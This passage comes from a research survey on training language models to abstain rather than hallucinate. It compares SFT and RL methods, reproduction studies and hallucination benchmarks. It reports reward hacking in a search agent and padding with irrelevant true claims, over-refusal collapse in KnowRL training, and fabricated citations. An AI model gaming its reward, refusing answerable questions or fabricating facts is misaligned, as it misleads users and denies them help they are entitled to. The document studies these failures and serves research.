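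| Training | Answerable: correct | Wrong | Refused | Unanswerable: refused | Refused and explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| SFT | 55.4% | 27.3% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| RL | 53.3% | 34.2% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| SFT, then RL | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| SFT with more demonstrations | 47.1% | 28.8% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |

RL alone taught the model to refuse almost as often as SFT followed by RL did, but it rarely taught the model to explain why. Starting with SFT added 3 points to refusals and nearly 47 to correct explanations. On answerable questions, it reduced wrong answers by about 12 per 100 but added 8 unnecessary refusals.

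Part of this benefit may come from the subjects the demonstrations covered. Liang and colleagues drew the SFT examples and much of the test from the same groups of AbstentionBench questions, which include medicine and fact-checking. The RL problems were all mathematics, so a model trained with RL alone got less practice on the other subjects.

The last row compares imitation with RL more fairly because it adds demonstrations for the RL questions and trains for the same number of steps. The resulting model was the most cautious. It refused and explained more unanswerable questions than the combined method, but gave 10 fewer correct answers per 100 answerable ones. R-Tuning and TruthRL differed in much the same way with Llama in the CalibraRL study.

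However, Abstain-R1 is not designed to stop fabrication. On answerable problems, its reward is higher for a wrong answer than for "I don't know", which encourages the model to guess when it can't find the answer, as with a question about an obscure person's birthday.

### A cold start that made things worse

Zhang and colleagues also ran CalibraRL after an SFT stage based on R-Tuning. Truthfulness was 11.0 points lower than with CalibraRL alone for Llama and 5.3 points lower for Qwen. The table gives the converted averages for both models.

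| Training | Llama: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 40.8% |
| R-Tuning, then CalibraRL | 42.1% | 25.2% | 32.6% | 42.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% |

The drop in truthfulness overstates the harm from the cold start, because the models with the SFT stage also gave more correct answers. Llama answered 17 more questions per 100, getting 6 right and 11 wrong. But answering more often doesn't explain the whole drop, because TruthRL, with no SFT stage, gave the same share of correct answers with Llama (42.2%) and about 5 fewer wrong answers per 100. Training with R-Tuning first therefore seems to have made the model somewhat worse at choosing which questions to answer.

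Strangely, a stage meant to teach abstention led to less of it. After R-Tuning alone, Llama abstained on 53.4% of questions. If the combined run started from a similar model, RL then turned about 21 abstentions per 100 questions into answers, of which about 12 were right. That is consistent with a reward that favours answering when the chance of being right is above roughly 50%. RL corrected some of the over-refusal that SFT had taught, but ended with a worse balance than RL on the original model.

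In the customer-support study, adding the SFT stage to GRPO also slightly raised the rate of flagged answers, from 8.6% to 9.4%, and made the agent answer less often. However, the agent addressed the customer's need more often.

### When SFT should come first

These results are easier to reconcile given what the starting model can already do. GRPO can reinforce a reply only if it appears among the samples. Before training, Abstain-R1's base model refused 9.4% of unanswerable questions but gave a correct explanation for only 0.6%. If those rates applied to every question, about 55% of groups of eight samples would contain a refusal, but only about 5% would contain one with a correct explanation. RL would then have many refusals to reinforce but very few correct explanations, which fits the results.

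A cold start could add little in the CalibraRL study because the models already abstained often when prompted, Llama on 36% of questions and Qwen on 25%, and "I don't know" was the only behaviour they had to learn. A cold start is more useful for a model such as Granite in Jha and colleagues' experiment, which abstained on only 0.03% of competition problems.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, give more direct evidence that a cold start may need to teach little. They trained a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics and measured the share of test problems it solved in at least one of two attempts. The model solved 35.0% with GRPO alone, 60.7% with SFT on correct worked solutions before GRPO, and 69.3% when that SFT instead used only eight three-line examples, all containing wrong sums such as 655 + 115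 = 26.

Those eight examples could teach the layout of a solution but not how to do arithmetic. Across 361 versions of the SFT data, accuracy after SFT barely correlated with accuracy after RL. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to lay out a solution, while RL teaches it to get the solution right. They tested one small model that had not yet learned the format, so a chat model that already knows it would probably gain less from SFT. RL can also correct wrong sums more easily than invented birthdays, because a model can't work out a person's birthday.

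SFT can also leave too little variety for RL to learn from. R-Tuning's usual labels treat a question as either known or unknown, so training pushes the model towards always answering it or always abstaining. If the model abstains half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses will be all answers or all abstentions. If it abstains 95% of the time, about two-thirds of groups will be all abstentions, and in those groups the reward can't affect whether it answers or abstains. This may have hurt CalibraRL after R-Tuning, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure variety, and RL still had some effect, since their model abstained less than with R-Tuning alone.

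Habits learned from demonstrations can also persist through RL. Stoianov and colleagues suspect that their SFT agent learned when GPT-5.5 tended to answer, ask or leave the conversation, and that GRPO only partly changed those habits. Filtering out conversations with hallucinated answers had made the problem worse. Those in which GPT-5.5 had not answered stayed in the data, and the trained agent left 23% of conversations, up from 15%.

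A cold start for abstention should therefore be short, and it should teach the model a reply it rarely produces without teaching it which questions to use it on. Jha and colleagues came close to this by placing "I don't know" labels at random. After RL, their model abstained much less than one trained on labels based on its failures. But both models gave far fewer correct answers than one trained with RL alone, so even a cold start that taught only the form of the reply did considerable harm.

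## Whether the reported gains hold outside the papers that report them

In most of these studies, the researchers who proposed a method also chose the model, the questions and the judge for testing it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five of other researchers' methods, first in the setups that the original papers describe and then on one model with one set of tests. None of the five reproduced in full, and on the common tests almost none improved on the model they started from.

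### Five methods rebuilt

Three of the methods are familiar. FLAME combines SFT on the model's own text with DPO on fact-checked pairs, KnowRL runs GRPO after a cold start, and FactGRPO is the reproduction's name for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' RL method for long answers.

FactAlign (Huang and Chen, 2024) uses KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, not a pair of answers to compare. An answer counts as good if its factual score is above the model's own average. A second term in the objective does the same for individual sentences, and the developers periodically collect new samples from the updated model. If an answer makes T claims, of which S have support, its score is

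F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), where P = S/T and R = min(1, S/K).

P is precision, and R measures detail up to a target of K supported claims. FactAlign sets K at 100.

FAITH (Dong and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers to a question to estimate whether the model has the knowledge to answer it and whether its replies reflect that knowledge. It adds this estimate to the prompt and trains the model using PPO, with a reward between −2 and +2 that depends on the estimate. It then uses retrieved documents to correct the model's answers.

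The table compares published results with those of the reproduction, each in the method's own setup. Changes are in percentage points.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography precision compared with standard SFT and DPO | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, share of answers preferred to those of standard SFT and DPO | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign retrained, F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
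| KnowRL's released model, SimpleQA precision | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH without retrieval, precision on questions classed as known | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Some of these failures are stronger evidence against the methods than others. FLAME's gain in accuracy held up in part, but the claim that it preserves helpfulness did not. Amatya and colleagues had to substitute other reward models because FLAME's were not released, which may explain some of the gap. FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. The retrained version showed no gain, but it left out the general preference data used in the original training. FactAlign's developers had also found no gain when they left out that data, so including it seems to matter more than the factual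 objective.

The FactGRPO run was only a partial test of the method, because it lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and updated only a small set of added weights. The FAITH run left out the retrieval stage, which accounts for most of the 10 points the full system gained in the original paper.

The FAITH model also never abstained, although the estimator classed between 17% and 56% of the questions in each test set as unknown. The estimates were informative, since the model answered "known" questions correctly more than twice as often as "unknown" ones, but training had not taught the model to use them when deciding whether to answer.

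### Precision that rises with refusals

KnowRL's gain on SimpleQA reproduced, but for an unwelcome reason. The score leaves refusals out of the denominator, and these are the counts on 500 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 | 440 | 51 | 2.0% |
| KnowRL's released model | 2 | 33 | 465 | 5.7% |

Precision nearly tripled, while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. If the trained model had picked 35 of the 449 attempted questions at random and kept the original answers, it would have got at least two right about one time in six. Wrong answers did fall, but a model that refused every question would have scored higher on correct minus incorrect answers. The original paper reported refusals on about 41% of a 300-question sample, so the released model also refuses much more often than the one described there.

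Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL themselves and found that it easily collapsed into refusing everything. The released code used a learning rate ten times the paper's and a smaller set of added weights, so they tried both settings.

| Settings | Cold start | Refusals, first fifth of training | Refusals, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the paper | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| From the paper | No | 7.2% | 96.8% |
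| From the released code | Yes | 0.9% | 98.4% |
| From the released code | No | 65.2% | 100% |

The cold start prevented the collapse only at the lower learning rate; with the released settings, it delayed the collapse. The researchers also found a formatting error that hid more than half of the facts in each response from the fact-checker, but fixing it made no difference to the collapse.

KnowRL's reward explains why training favoured refusal. The stable run ended with an average reward of about −0.64, whereas a refusal earns +1 for correctness and would still have earned 0 after the one-point deduction for a bad layout. The collapsed policy would therefore have scored higher than the stable one. The cold start may have helped by making refusals so rare that GRPO seldom sampled one. In an early version, it cut refusals on 300 test questions from 22.7% to 3.7%. That would reduce the share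 of eight-sample groups containing a refusal to reinforce from 87% to 26%.

### The same model and the same tests

To compare the methods on the same model, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each one. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, TruthfulQA, 495 requests for biographies and the 253 varied requests of Alpaca Fact. The SimpleQA table gives each method's share of wrong answers, calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates, and its abstention rate after the SFT stage alone.

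| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained after SFT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 86.0% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | no SFT stage |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 83.1% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 41.6% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The starting model already abstained on four-fifths of these questions, which left little room for improvement. FLAME removed about 4 wrong answers per 100 and lost almost no correct ones, a small gain that a comparison of accuracy alone would miss. FactGRPO and FAITH made the model much worse. FactGRPO gave 38 more wrong answers per 100 than the starting model and only 2 more correct ones, yet it has the highest F-score in the comparison (6.6 against 5.7 for the starting model). Wei and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in the score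 when they introduced it.

FactGRPO and FAITH are both RL methods, but the last column shows that the damage occurred in the SFT stage. FAITH's demonstrations are short correct answers to quiz questions. After imitating them, the model abstained on 0.1% of questions, down from 81%, much as Schulman and Goldberg had predicted. PPO then had almost no abstentions to reward and did not bring them back.

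On TruthfulQA, the starting model answered 41.6% of questions correctly. FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL stayed within 2 points of that, while FactGRPO fell to 23.1% and FAITH to 17.0%.

Long answers changed less. The next table covers the biographies. The last two columns leave out claims irrelevant to the request, and F1@K uses a target of 20 supported claims.

| Method | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
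|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

FAITH has the best precision because it learned to answer requests for a biography with about three words. Apart from that artefact, the only statistically significant improvement is FactGRPO's rise of 0.017 in the last column, but that rise was no longer significant when the researchers raised the target from 20 claims to 23.

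Amatya and colleagues conclude that the choice between on-policy RL and offline preference training matters little. Neither type of training did better than the starting model, and the stage after SFT changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points and long-answer precision by less than 3 points. On TruthfulQA, for example, FactGRPO's RL stage corrected 38 wrong answers but made 42 correct ones wrong. Amatya and colleagues suggest that SFT sets the format and length of the answers, leaving little for the next stage to change.

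That conclusion is less certain than the numbers behind it, because the reward and the data varied along with the training method, and the FactGRPO and FAITH runs were both short. In some runs, training hardly improved the reward. KnowRL's average reward rose by 0.004 from a starting value of −0.392, and FLAME's answers scored slightly lower on FLAME's own measure than those of the starting model. Such runs can't show whether a higher reward would have made the answers more accurate.

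### True statements that don't answer the question

The reproduction also found the kind of padding that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had tried to prevent by adding a relevance term to S/(T + 1), the main part of FactGRPO's reward. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model said it wasn't sure it had any information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named three famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance. The same model described the Shaolin Temple when asked about the humorist Shaolin.

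These replies don't fabricate anything about their subjects, and the model admits its ignorance. But a plain "I don't know" contains no claims, so it gets a reward of 0, the same as a biography in which every claim is false. A model that lacks the knowledge can therefore raise its reward only by saying something else.

The examples come from a run that omitted the relevance term by mistake. When Amatya and colleagues restored it, the results hardly changed, because the term contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3. There is no sign that RL caused the padding here. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that answered at length. The reward formula does create an incentive to pad, but a tenth of the published training may have been too little for the model to exploit it.

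A longer run by another developer did go wrong in a similar way. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent trained on the reward

R = f + b,

where f measures how far the words of the final answer match the reference answer. The other part, b, is a weighted sum of four terms for behaviour, with a bonus for answers that share words with the retrieved passages and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches.

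At step 500, the agent answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000 that had fallen to 19.9%, while the training reward was about 0.50 and 88% of answers counted as grounded in the retrieved text. Around step 1,300 the run broke down completely. After the maximum response length was doubled, the breakdown recurred about a hundred steps later.

The agent could earn b without being right, so Verma changed the reward to

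R = f + f·σ(f)·b.

A completely wrong answer has f = 0 and now gets no reward for good behaviour. Verma reports that this ended the reward hacking, but it would not help on questions so hard that f is nearly always zero.

The run is an example of reward hacking, and it doesn't test a penalty on fabrication. The reward gave no credit for wrong answers or for abstaining, and it deducted nothing for wrong answers. The size of the fall is also uncertain. Some of Verma's evaluations during training used about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Even in two later evaluations with 500 questions per dataset, the same version of the agent scored 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

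### How far the scoring moves the results

Scores for long answers are just as unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran the same claim extractor twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. They also varied other parts of the scoring, and several of these changed the results more than any of the five methods did.

The source of evidence mattered most. The starting model's biographies had a precision of 35.1% when the checker searched the web, but 14.0% when it used only the person's Wikipedia article. The ranking of the methods also changed, as FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the starting model with web search but above it with Wikipedia. Both precision figures are lowered by fabricated claims and by true claims missing from the evidence.

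The choice of judge affects results even for short answers, which are easier to grade. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, as the judge, up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels changed, and the starting model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%. The large losses of FactGRPO and FAITH appeared under both judges.

How a study scores replies that contain no claims the checker can test can have a still larger effect. Most of FAITH's replies to the varied requests were of this kind. FAITH's precision is 10.1% if they count as zero and 78.1% if they are excluded.

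Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand, without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on whether the web evidence supported the claim in 78% of cases. In those cases, their labels confirmed 97% of the automatic checker's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. Precision scores are therefore probably too low. The same fault would matter more in training, because a reward built on this checker would penalise many true claims.

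### What the reproduction leaves open

These results are a reason to distrust small published gains, but they don't show that the methods can't work. Amatya and colleagues used one 8-billion-parameter model for the shared tests, updated only small adapters, trained for less time than some of the original papers did, and ran each method once. FLAME was at a particular disadvantage because its central idea is to train a model on its own text, but the demonstrations in these tests came from Llama 2 70B and from people.

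The study also left out the most relevant methods. It didn't test TruthRL, whose simple three-way reward produced some of the largest reductions in wrong answers, or any form of SFT with "I don't know" labels, such as R-Tuning. Of the five methods it did test, only KnowRL and FAITH give any credit for abstaining.

Single runs are a problem throughout this research. Verma estimates how many runs per method a fair comparison needs. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation σ, then detecting a true difference of Δ four times out of five takes about

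n = 15.7·σ²/Δ²

runs of each method. With σ at 5 points, that means 16 runs for a difference of 5 points and about 99 for a difference of 2. The right value of σ for training on factual questions may be quite different. Still, chance is a poor explanation for the 43-point gap in Llama's wrong answers between TruthRL's binary and three-way rewards, and a plausible one for the differences of a few points that separate TruthRL from its successors.

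### Deployed models on AA-Omniscience

Commercial models are much larger than those in the experiments, and outside testers can measure how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. The benchmark's net score ranges from −100 to 100 and works like the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

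The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. This measures what a model does when it lacks the answer. A rate of 86% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it did not get right, not that 86% of all its answers were false.

If the net score is exactly correct minus incorrect, any two of the published figures determine the rest. The table calculates the rest this way for three models. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions most models had mastered. Those for GPT-5.5 come from the original version, as reported in Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* (2026).

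| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of any model on the revised test, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Carbon attempted about 63 questions per 100 and got 93% of them right, while Fable attempted 90 and got 76% of those right. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about 54% as much harm as a correct answer does good, and Carbon is better otherwise.

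Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But its net score was no higher than Fable's 46, so it answered at most about half the questions correctly. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the older version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. A model can achieve that by abstaining on nearly every question.

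Net scores have risen quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same version. Developers don't seem to have achieved this by training on the published questions, because across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of the revised test differed by only 0.2 points on average.

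The developers' relative positions have changed too. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's early lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI to their models' greater knowledge. By April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. In the latest results, Anthropic's model answers the most questions correctly and Google's models have the lowest hallucination rates. The tendency to guess therefore seems to change from one release to the next, rather than being a lasting feature of how a company trains its models.

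### Longer conversations and web search

Deployed models look better when tested on short questions. *HalluHard* (2026) tests them in 950 conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation has an opening question and two follow-ups. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source it cites doesn't exist or doesn't support it.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports results for models from late 2025 that newer ones have since replaced. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and 30% with it, and GPT-5.2 Thinking had rates of 53.8% and 38.2%. Larger models hallucinated less than smaller ones in the same family. Reasoning helped in some cases, but more reasoning led to longer answers with more claims that could be wrong.

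Search worked best against invented sources. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's citations that failed the first check fell from 38.6% to 7.0% with search. Its failures on the second check fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, while GPT-5.2 Thinking's were still 51.6% with search. Some of the remaining failures are misreadings rather than fabrications from a lack of knowledge. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports the same weakness in Google's search summaries. Correct answers to SimpleQA questions rose from 85% to 91% after an upgrade from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. An AI model did the checking, and Google disputes the study.

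Errors also build up within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in a model's first reply appeared again in later ones. This resembles the self-delusion Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own earlier text as evidence. But in programming, hallucination rates fell in later turns, perhaps because the requests became narrower.

A smaller experiment with 350 short questions tests abstention more directly. The Decoder reports that models tended to abstain when asked about things the researchers had invented, but fabricated far more often about real but obscure ones, such as rarely cited papers and works in local galleries. HalluHard suggests that a model has seen fragments about such subjects, enough to prompt an answer but not to make it correct. This fits the earlier finding that recognising a name can stop a model from refusing. Tests made up only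 of invented entities, which several training papers use, therefore probably overstate how well a model will abstain on real questions.

### Why finished products can't settle the comparison

None of these scores shows whether SFT or RL reduced the guessing. The Decoder notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 38 points lower than the earlier Gemini 3's. A drop that large could come from new demonstrations of abstention, an RL penalty for wrong answers, a different system prompt, or several of these at once.

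Model size and pretraining data also change between releases. A model that learns more facts will give fewer wrong answers even if it guesses just as readily, so neither the net score nor the number of errors isolates its willingness to abstain. The hallucination rate comes closer, but the questions a stronger model still can't answer are harder and more obscure, and may be easier to recognise as unknown.

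The product under test may include more than one model. Artificial Analysis lists the Claude models with a "fallback", which for Claude Fable 5 was the older Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8 presumably answered some of the questions. Results also vary slightly with the amount of reasoning allowed, as when GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at the next setting up.

Developers' published accounts of their training are too general to show whether the reported gains hold elsewhere. Meta described teaching Llama 3 to refuse but didn't report measurements of the model with and without the extra data. OpenAI compared o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini but didn't explain what had changed in training. Outsiders could separate the effects of the training stages if a developer released a copy of the model after each one, along with abstention rates for every copy. The developers of Tülu 3 released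 such copies, and Kirichenko and colleagues used them to measure how each stage affected abstention.
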